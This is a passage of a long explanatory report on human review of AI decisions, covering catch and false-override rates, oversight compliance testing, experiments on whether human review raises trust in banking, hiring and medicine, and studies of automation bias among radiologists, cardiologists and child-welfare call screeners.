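If the office has measured both rates, it can also calculate *d* from them as *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* is the inverse of Φ.

The table applies this to the 10,000 applications, of which the AI gets 500 wrong. The values of *d* and *k* are invented.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Mistakes left |
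|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive (*d* = 1.5), reluctant to override (*k* = 2.5) | 16% | 0.6% | 79 | 59 | 480 |
| Less sensitive (*d* = 1.5), quick to override (*k* = 1) | 69% | 15.9% | 346 | 1,507 | 1,661 |
| More sensitive (*d* = 2.5), reluctant to override (*k* = 2.5) | 50% | 0.6% | 250 | 59 | 309 |
| More sensitive (*d* = 2.5), quick to override (*k* = 1) | 93% | 15.9% | 467 | 1,507 | 1,540 |

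Telling a less sensitive reviewer to be more suspicious raises his catch rate from 16% to 69%, but it also more than triples the office's mistakes, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one. Better information, such as a prominent link to the applicant's letter, would raise his sensitivity and reduce mistakes without making him more suspicious in general.

The override rate is a poor guide to how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The two reviewers who are quick to override do so in 18.5% and 19.7% of cases, although one is much better at this than the other. Some official guidance, Green reports, treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, but an office could satisfy such guidance by overriding at random.

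Unfairness is harder to measure than inaccuracy. The housing refusal was wrong under the office's own rules. But if the model refuses shift workers more often than other applicants, whether that is an error depends on whether fairness means equal refusal rates, equal error rates or something else. Langer and colleagues therefore say that someone has to choose a standard before anyone can count detections. Such work is at an early stage, and Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, describes moving from conceptual to empirical signal-detection analysis as "a first step".

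### Checklists and experiments

To calculate a catch rate, the office has to know which recommendations were wrong. One way is to add seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong output, to the reviewers' queue. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts empirical tests like this with checklists, which record whether the overseer has had training or whether a stop button exists. A checklist is cheap, but an office can complete one without reducing any risk. Experiments provide direct evidence of performance, but they require specialist staff, the results may not transfer to another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of personnel.

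The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear answer. But a clear pass can also mislead, since the nine-second reviewer could get one. The paper also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify it afterwards as the best available.

### What defenders of review can reply

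Defenders of human review can accept much of this criticism and still object that removing the reviewer removes someone applicants can appeal to. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what would make it effective.

But the office could let the system decide straightforward cases and move its reviewers to appeals, so people could still get a hearing without routine review. This would remove a check on decisions that nobody appeals, and Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal.

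Defenders can also reply that officials made mistakes before they had AI. Suppose staff working alone got 800 of the 10,000 applications wrong. The AI alone would get 500 wrong, and adding the weakest reviewer in the table who still reduces errors would bring that down to 480. It would be unreasonable to reject this arrangement for being imperfect, but the AI accounts for 300 of the 320 mistakes avoided and the reviewer for only 20. The comparison with the past therefore supports using the AI but gives little reason to pay somebody to review it. To judge review itself, the office has to compare the AI's results with and without a reviewer.

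### Where the three views part

Supporters of human review, its critics, and those who would test it as a control disagree on five points. The table gives the position each view leads to on each.

| Point | Supporters | Critics | Those who would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on trust | People have good reason to accept a decision that a person has checked. | Review wins trust for systems that don't deserve it. | Trust should depend on how well the review performs. |
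| Effect on errors | Reviewers correct mistakes because they know things the model doesn't. | Reviewers can't reliably spot mistakes, and they add their own. | The result depends on sensitivity and response bias, which the deployer has to measure. |
| Effect of design | Training, authority and clear information make review effective. | Better design may help somewhat, but it cannot justify a bad or unjust system. | Design can decide whether review works, so deployers should test each version. |
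| Value of the record | It shows who decided and why, and it exposes faults in the model. | It shows that somebody signed, and it identifies a person to blame. | It is useful if it helps an outsider find out whether the review worked. |
| Scale | Deployers can hire more reviewers or send them only the difficult cases. | More cases mean less attention to each and more automatic approval. | Tests should use realistic workloads and include the method of selecting cases. |

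## Do people trust an AI decision more when a human has reviewed it?

Supporters and critics of human review both expect it to make people more willing to accept AI decisions, but they disagree about whether it should. In experiments, people often prefer a reviewed decision to one that AI made alone, although some studies found no difference. However, people often trust a person working with AI less than a person working without it, at least in medicine.

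Some of the experiments record what people do when money is at stake, while others ask people to rate an imaginary decision. Most put participants in the position of a customer, applicant or patient, but one lets them correct the algorithm themselves.

### Bank customers and their advisers

The best evidence about behaviour comes from a field experiment at a large German savings bank. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers followed investment advice more closely when a banker had worked on it with an AI. The investments were personal loans from an online lending platform, so customers had to judge whether strangers would repay.

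The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict defaults, and it was right 73% of the time on loans outside the training data. In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches each judged ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. The bankers had the final say and could earn €10 for a correct recommendation. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were on average three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). With so few bankers, though, the test could have missed a real drop in accuracy of several points.

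In the second stage, research assistants recruited 137 customers at the same branches, and the main analysis covers 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They decided once without advice and again with it, and at least one customer in ten would receive the real result of one decision. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice:

- 45 customers received the AI's advice;
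- 42 received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI;
- 43 received the same advice as the second group, but the researchers described it as a banker's and did not mention the AI.

The banker's advice was actually the most common recommendation among the bankers who had judged each loan, so it may have been better than a single banker's usually is. Both the AI and the banker gave the right recommendation for seven of the ten loans.

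On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when the AI advised alone. In an analysis of all ten loans that adjusted for differences in the advice and in customers' initial choices, the estimated effect of involving a banker was 15.5 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

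The effect was 21.3 points for loans the adviser rated as riskier than moderate and 9.4 points for the others. The smaller estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the evidence that risk strengthens the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

Customers who were told that the advice came from a banker and an AI together followed it slightly less often than customers who believed that a banker had worked alone, but the 5.4-point difference was not statistically significant. If customers had valued the combination of two advisers, they should have followed the joint advice more often. The comparison is imperfect because only the customers who knew about the AI received a figure for its accuracy, while the others learned about the banker's experience and financial stake in good advice.

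Yang and colleagues estimate that following the banker raised customers' final payoffs to about 45% above those of customers with AI advice alone, with the gain coming from the riskier loans.

### Why the banker made a difference

To find out why customers responded this way, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 with 100 German-speaking participants and analysed the responses of 87. Everyone received the same advice on the same ten loans and was told it was correct about 70% of the time. The only difference was whether the advice came from an AI or from a banker who had worked with one. The banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 7.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

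Participants had guessed beforehand how accurate each kind of adviser would be. On average, they guessed close to 70% for the AI and less for bankers, so a belief that bankers predict better can't explain the result. Their expectations of a banker working with AI didn't explain it either.

The researchers also asked about emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser. The banker's involvement raised emotional trust among participants who had been unsure of their initial decisions, and this increase accounted for about four percentage points of extra agreement with the advice. Participants who were more certain did not respond this way.

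The evidence for emotional trust is only suggestive. Participants described their feelings after making their final decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already followed the advice. When the researchers added emotional trust to their main analysis, the effect of the banker fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remains unexplained. Participants also answered the questions about cognitive trust, meaning belief in the adviser's competence, inconsistently, so the study could have missed its influence. The finding about accuracy is firmer because everyone received the same figure.

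The customers' extra trust made them money, but it was unwarranted by the causal standard of Jacovi and colleagues, because the banker's advice was no more accurate than the AI's. The same comfort would presumably have led them to follow bad advice too.

Suppose a banker's involvement leads customers to follow the advice in 15 more decisions out of every 100, whether or not the advice is good. Customers can only invest or not invest, so each of those 15 decisions is reversed. If the advice is right 70% of the time, ten or eleven of the reversals are improvements and four or five are mistakes. If it is right only 40% of the time, six are improvements and nine are mistakes. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a human in the loop may encourage people to rely too much on a poor service, and they recommend continuously monitoring its quality.

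One could defend the customers on the grounds that reassurance has some value in itself. Participants in the online experiment were not significantly more likely to say that the adviser shared responsibility when a banker was involved, which counts against a second defence, that a banker shares the blame if an investment fails. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, Irlenbusch (2026) makes the more general point that people's acceptance or use of an AI does not show that they rely on it appropriately.

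### People who can correct the algorithm themselves

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied people who could do the reviewing themselves, unlike the bank's customers, who relied on somebody else's review. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test from nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They earned more for accurate predictions.

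Before each set of five students, participants chose to receive predictions from either a statistical model or another person. They knew both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected the predictions so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles on the same student. One group of 108 had to submit the predictions unchanged, while the other 184 participants could adjust them.

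Participants who couldn't make adjustments chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although the human was equally accurate. The chance to adjust raised this share by seven percentage points (*p* = 0.01). It also increased participants' confidence in the predictions they submitted, from 41 to 48 on a scale of 0 to 100. The task came from an earlier experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which also found that people use an algorithm more if they can make small corrections to it.

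Their greater confidence was misplaced, because their adjustments slightly raised the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (*p* = 0.04). Participants had been paying attention, since they changed 63% of the predictions, but they did not focus on the least accurate ones. They adjusted 60% of the predictions that were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, compared with 64% of the others. When they did adjust a very inaccurate prediction, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the rest. They also made smaller changes to the algorithm's predictions than to nearly identical ones from a person, which is consistent with automation bias.

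A likely reason for the poor corrections is that participants had only the information the model used. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, a low prediction would have looked sensible to the participant too. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about reviewers who have extra facts, such as the housing applicant's letter. It does show that being able to intervene can increase use and confidence while making the results worse.

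Participants still wanted humans to monitor algorithms that make important decisions. When asked how often humans should do this, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average.

### Job seekers choosing who decides

A study of hiring tests more directly whether affected people value review because it prevents mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. This was a conjoint experiment, in which the systems' features varied at random so the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced the choice.

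Respondents chose between systems that differed in features such as who made the decision and what share of qualified applicants was wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which AI made a suggestion and a human decided than one in which AI decided alone. Reducing wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had almost the same effect, at 28.5 points. The right to have a person re-examine a rejection added 15.6 points, the option of a human evaluation from the start 12.9, a meaningful explanation 12.8 and an independent audit for bias 6.8.

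Respondents valued an appeal about the same at error rates of 10% and 30%, with any change smaller than three points. If people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, it should be worth more to them when the system makes more mistakes. For example, if appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, they would help five out of 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10% and fifteen at 30%. Human involvement did not become more valuable at higher error rates either. It was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest.

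Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value these procedures partly as a sign of respect, but acknowledge other explanations. Respondents may have doubted that appeals work well at an employer whose system makes many mistakes, or they may have assumed that any system with an appeal had a lower error rate than stated.

Another result is harder to explain by error correction. In some of the imaginary systems, AI screened the applicants first and a human decided only among those who passed, so anyone the AI rejected got no human review. Respondents still preferred this arrangement to AI alone by 25.7 points, only three points less than their preference for having a human make every decision. That three-point gap did not widen as errors increased. Some respondents may not have noticed the difference, since they saw only the description "AI screens applicants first, human decides", but a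 real job advertisement could easily be just as vague.

These choices were hypothetical, and appealing or getting a human decision took respondents no time or effort. Employers also shouldn't treat applications as a sign of trust. In the same survey, respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24 on a five-point scale, while their belief that such hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85.

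### Studies that found little or no effect

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from human oversight. The 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had rejected a loan application. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether a human oversaw the system and whether Kim could contest the result. They also varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

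Human oversight had no measurable effect on how fair participants thought the process was (*p* = 0.95). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. In exploratory analyses, oversight slightly lowered ratings of the bank's consistency and freedom from bias. Yet in written comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version of the story already had it.

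The results may differ from those in hiring for several reasons. In the loan story, a bank employee looked only at cases where the system had low confidence, so participants could not tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's. Wang and colleagues point out that their study specified who decides rather than who supervises, and that respondents had to choose one system over another. A direct comparison makes a difference more noticeable than a single story does. Fairness ratings also do not quite measure trust, since someone can consider a process fair and still doubt its result. The sample of 267 people, spread over 24 versions of the story, may also have been too small to reveal a small effect.

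The bank employee's limited role is probably not the whole explanation. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants themselves received a pass or fail result on a qualification test. Some learned that an algorithm had made the final decision, and others that its decision was then considered case by case. According to Yurrita and colleagues, the study found no evidence that people considered the second process fairer. They also cite an experiment by Nagtegaal in which public employees did consider it fairer when managers made decisions about them with the help of an algorithm.

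A small Greek study offers weaker evidence that human review increases trust than it appears to. Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Ties of Trust*, showed 29 participants two charts of how polarising political speeches were and asked them to rate how accurate the charts seemed on a five-point scale. Fourteen believed that ChatGPT had produced both charts. The other fifteen learned that humans had validated the second one. Their average rating rose from 2.93 for the first chart to 3.93 for the second, and the paper concludes that human involvement significantly increases trust.

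But ratings also rose in the group that heard nothing about validation, from 2.86 to 3.50, so people probably found the second chart more convincing anyway. The fair comparison is between the two groups' ratings of the second chart, 3.93 and 3.50, whose confidence intervals overlap. When everyone then learned that data journalists had checked the chart, the averages were 3.93 and 3.86. In interviews, some participants worried that journalists would be politically biased, so the choice of reviewer may matter as much as having a review at all.

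### Patients, and what the alternative is

Medical studies often compare a doctor who uses AI with one who doesn't, and their results are less favourable to human review. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, presented 2,280 participants with scenarios in which patients received identical medical advice, labelled as coming from an AI, a human physician or a human with AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic under both labels that mentioned AI than under the human one, and were less willing to follow it when they believed AI was involved.

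*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment with 1,276 adults, also found lower trust in doctors who used AI. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when AI was not mentioned, 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis, and 3.66 when the doctor used it only for administrative work. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16 with diagnostic AI.

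*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes a similar result from an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults, in which trust was lowest when the doctor used AI "extensively". It also describes an experiment that measured behaviour, in which Longoni and co-authors offered people a free stress diagnosis. 40% enrolled if a human would perform it and 26% if a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same. The experiment compared a person with a computer alone, so it shows reluctance to use AI but not whether human review would overcome it.

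Patients accept AI under a doctor's control in some circumstances. In the focus group study *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three participants would choose a radiology practice that used AI to investigate a suspected serious disease, but they wanted doctors to remain responsible for the final diagnosis. Biały and colleagues describe research in which people's trust in AI did not improve when they learned that it outperformed doctors, but rose sharply when they could choose between the AI and a doctor, even though the researchers heavily nudged them towards the AI.

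The bank experiment found no significant penalty for disclosing the AI, but its estimate was in the same direction as the medical results. With 42 and 43 customers in the two groups, it could easily have missed a small penalty. So whether review "increases trust" depends on what the organisation did before. A benefits office may gain trust if it adds human review to automated decisions, but it may lose trust if its staff used to decide everything without AI.

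There is less evidence about public services. The University of Tokyo's *Faculty news* lists an online experiment by Naomi Aoki on public trust in AI, whose title mentions the importance of assuring people that humans are still in the decision loop. Attitudes may also have changed since the experiments with bank customers and Zurich students, which took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey about decisions such as loans, hiring and release from prison, reports that people have become less accepting of AI.

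The table compares the main experiments. "Behaviour" means that participants' choices affected what they earned, and "stated" means that they gave ratings or made hypothetical choices.

| Study | Design and sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, field experiment | 130 German bank customers; advice from AI, from a banker with AI, or from a banker with the AI undisclosed | Behaviour: final investment matches the advice | Banker with AI 15.5 points above AI alone; no significant difference between the two banker labels |
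| Yang and colleagues, online experiment | 87 German speakers; identical advice from AI or from a banker with AI | Behaviour: final investment matches the advice | Banker with AI 7.1 points above AI alone |
| Sele and Chugunova | 292 participants, mostly students; predictions fixed or adjustable | Behaviour: choice of an algorithm over an equally accurate person | 66% when fixed, 7 points more when adjustable; adjustments reduced accuracy |
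| Wang and colleagues | 1,919 American job seekers; pairs of imaginary hiring systems | Stated: preferred system | Human decision after an AI suggestion 28.7 points above AI alone; appeal adds 15.6 |
| Yurrita and colleagues | 267 participants; story about a rejected loan | Stated: fairness of the process | No effect of oversight; clear effect of a right to contest |
| Paraschou and colleagues | 29 participants; charts from ChatGPT, with or without human validation | Stated: accuracy of the chart | 3.93 with validation, 3.50 without; intervals overlap |
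| Reis and colleagues | 2,280 participants; medical advice labelled AI, human or both | Stated: reliability, empathy, willingness to follow | Both AI labels rated below human |
| *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* | 1,276 adults; doctors with and without AI | Stated: trustworthiness, willingness to book | Lower for doctors who use AI, whatever they use it for |

### Review before the decision and review on appeal

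Most of these results are about human involvement in the original decision. Two of the experiments also tested the right to have a decision looked at again, and people valued that right in both.

In the loan story, the right to contest strongly affected fairness ratings, but oversight had no effect. Yurrita and colleagues tested two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and supply more information, and the same system would reconsider the application. In the other, a new human reviewer would make a fresh decision from the original information. Participants rated the two equally fair overall, although an exploratory analysis suggested they thought the human appeal was more ethical.

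Neither appeal convinced participants that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second. Other research on appeals is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Vaccaro and co-authors in which none of the appeal designs made people think a decision was fairer. Wang and colleagues cite one by Lyons and co-authors in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it.

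Unlike the loan participants, the job seekers valued a human decision at the start more than an appeal. But both experiments suggest that neither kind of review replaces the other. In the loan experiment, the right to contest a decision improved fairness ratings by about the same amount whether or not a human had overseen the original decision. Job seekers valued an appeal slightly more if a human was already involved, although this difference disappeared under another statistical method.

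When an organisation's human review is meaningful enough to take its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, applicants may therefore lose a right to a second look that they value separately from the first review. However, none of these studies observed real people deciding whether to appeal, so they measure how much people value having the right, not how much they use it.

### Trust after people learn how the review was done

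No study described here told people how cursory a review had been and then measured their trust. In the bank experiment, the bankers judged ten loans twice each in about ten minutes, or roughly 30 seconds per judgement. The customers knew that a banker had worked with the AI, but the researchers did not test how they would have responded to knowing how little time the banker spent. The job seekers knew whether they could appeal but not how well the appeal process worked.

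The survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) comes closest to testing how people react to a careless reviewer. The researchers told all participants in the AI groups about the benefits of AI in public administration. They also warned some of them that people may be unable to assess AI decisions or contest them fully, or that the state may become too dependent on AI. They expected these warnings to reduce people's trust in government and their sense of control. But the warnings were about the use of AI in general, so even a large drop in trust would not be evidence about careless reviewers.

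Such information may matter, because the job seekers responded strongly to error rates when they had them. An experiment could use the two benefits offices imagined earlier, which send identical notices, though one has good reviewers and the other has poor ones. It would tell applicants how many of the AI's mistakes each office's reviewers correct. If trust fell only at the office with poor reviewers, that trust would be at least partly warranted.

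## Do reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Reviewers catch some of the AI's errors, but they usually missed more than half in the experiments that counted them. They also change some correct outputs to wrong ones, so reviewing an accurate AI's work can increase the total number of errors. Reviewers seem to do best when they have information that the AI lacks.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. If reviewers have a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, the share of wrong decisions after review is

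*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The term *e*(1 − *c*) counts the AI's errors that reviewers miss, and (1 − *e*)*f* counts the correct outputs that they spoil. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently *e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*).

The benefits office's limit of *f* < *c*/19 is this condition with an error rate of 5%.

The table shows what would happen on 10,000 cases with four AI systems if reviewers caught 41% of the errors and wrongly changed 1% of the correct outputs.

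| AI's error rate | AI's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 410 | 90 | 680 |
| 5% | 500 | 205 | 95 | 390 |
| 1% | 100 | 41 | 99 | 158 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 106 |

With the 5% system, these reviewers remove a net 110 mistakes, but with the 1% system they add a net 58. When a system's error rate is below about 2.4%, they add more mistakes than they remove. Few managers would call these reviewers careless, since they accept 99 of every 100 correct recommendations.

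Even with the 1% system, review is worthwhile for an office that considers the mistakes reviewers correct at least two and a half times as bad as the ones they introduce. A hospital that screens for cancer could easily take this view.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows the effect of false overrides in an experiment that used AI reviewers instead of people. A language model that reviewed its own answers detected errors at a higher rate than any other reviewer, but it produced no significant gain in accuracy because the model also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain.

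### Why a more accurate AI is harder to review

The table is based on the assumption that the same reviewers would perform equally well with every system, but their catch rate probably falls as the AI improves.

One reason reviewers miss the AI's errors is inattention. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a good AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

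The errors that remain are also likely to be harder to spot. A system that ignores applicants' letters makes mistakes that any attentive clerk can find. Once the developer fixes that fault, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will come from misleading files, and a reviewer who reads the same file may be misled too, as the Zurich students probably were.

Reviewers are also harder to test when the AI rarely errs. To estimate a catch rate of around 41% to within ten percentage points, the office needs about 93 wrong recommendations for which it knows the right answer. Finding that many would take about 1,900 files if the AI errs in 5% of cases and about 9,300 if it errs in 1%, and someone would have to establish the right answer in every file. Seeding the files with known errors avoids most of this work.

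### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers a 2023 mammography experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias. In that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. For each image, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

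| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a catch rate. The column before it gives the false override rate, since a radiologist who rated an image wrongly after a correct suggestion must have overridden it. Both rates were about 20% for the inexperienced group.

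With these figures and an AI error rate of 30% (the share of wrong suggestions among the last 40), the formula implies that the inexperienced radiologists would raise the share of wrong ratings to 38% and the very experienced group would lower it to 29%. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. The calculation treats every wrong category as equally bad, although a rating one step away from the right one may make little difference to a patient.

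The experiment has other limits. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The radiologists also saw an AI suggestion for every image, so the results don't show how many of the twelve they would have misread without one. If those images were unusually difficult, some of the apparent automation bias was ordinary error.

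*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but 7 of 30 when they saw the false finding. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. The most experienced readers stayed at 19, so expertise seems to have protected them completely here, though the group was tiny.

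The AI can also mislead reviewers when it finds nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

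The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is close to human review. The paper compares results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

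On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one raised more by chance.

For an organisation considering review, the average is less useful than the difference between two kinds of task. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). This supports Green's objection to having staff judge a system that predicts better than they do, at least where they have nothing to add.

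Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that gave people from the same pool different tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Those classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The paper's hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, which would fit both results.

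The losses may not apply to every period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

A much larger update covers only generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Many of the tasks involved people and AI producing something together, and the measures include speed and creative quality, so the update is less informative about catching errors than the 2024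 paper.

Losses can arise when reviewers reject correct AI output. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, April 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of them without the AI and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They therefore rejected about 16 of every 100 correct flags.

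The AI did less well on the other patients, also flagging 18 of the 50 with moderate narrowing. Playford and colleagues, who developed the system, argue that those patients showed signs of heart damage and may need attention too. The AI also applies clinical guidelines to the ultrasound measurements, which probably helped it agree with the expert panel. Still, the cardiologists' main problem was that they relied on the AI too little, and a warning about automation bias would presumably have made that worse.

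### Call screeners who resisted miscalculated scores

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from real work, in the Allegheny County evaluation that Green mentions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied screeners, the staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical model gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

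A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so some families received a lower or higher score than they should have. The county disclosed the fault. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions in thousands of cases up to December 2017.

Screeners referred 66% of all cases flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those the fault had flagged by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the screeners had noticed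 real problems.

The scores did influence them, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the model's launch. Ignoring the scores altogether therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

The researchers treated the recalculated score as correct, so the study shows only that screeners resisted a calculation fault. It doesn't measure how often they spotted properly calculated scores that were misleading. The gap between 66% and 57% is also modest, since screeners overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and about a third of all flags. The study can't establish how many of those overrides were mistakes, because the county expected staff to consider facts outside the score.

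### Clinicians who did better with AI

Some recent medical trials report clear improvements when doctors work with AI. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez summarises. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. It reduced the reading workload by 44%, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one growth in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without it.

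Supporters of human review can fairly cite these trials as evidence that a doctor with AI can be safe and effective in ordinary care. But both trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't. Neither included a group in which the AI decided alone, so they don't measure what the doctor adds to the AI.

The trials may still help explain when checking is easy. Sánchez suggests that screening software works well because it points to a particular spot, which a doctor can quickly look at and judge. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is untested, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

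### Tests with language models

Much of this evidence concerns older technology. Allegheny's model dates from 2016, and most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used AI that did not generate text. The age of the technology matters less for the mammography results, because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and studied how people responded. Later experiments used language models, though often ones now several generations old.

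Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and co-authors in which 50 physicians, some with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access benefited very little from the model's stronger performance, but they chose what to ask it, so they were using it as a reference more than reviewing its decisions.

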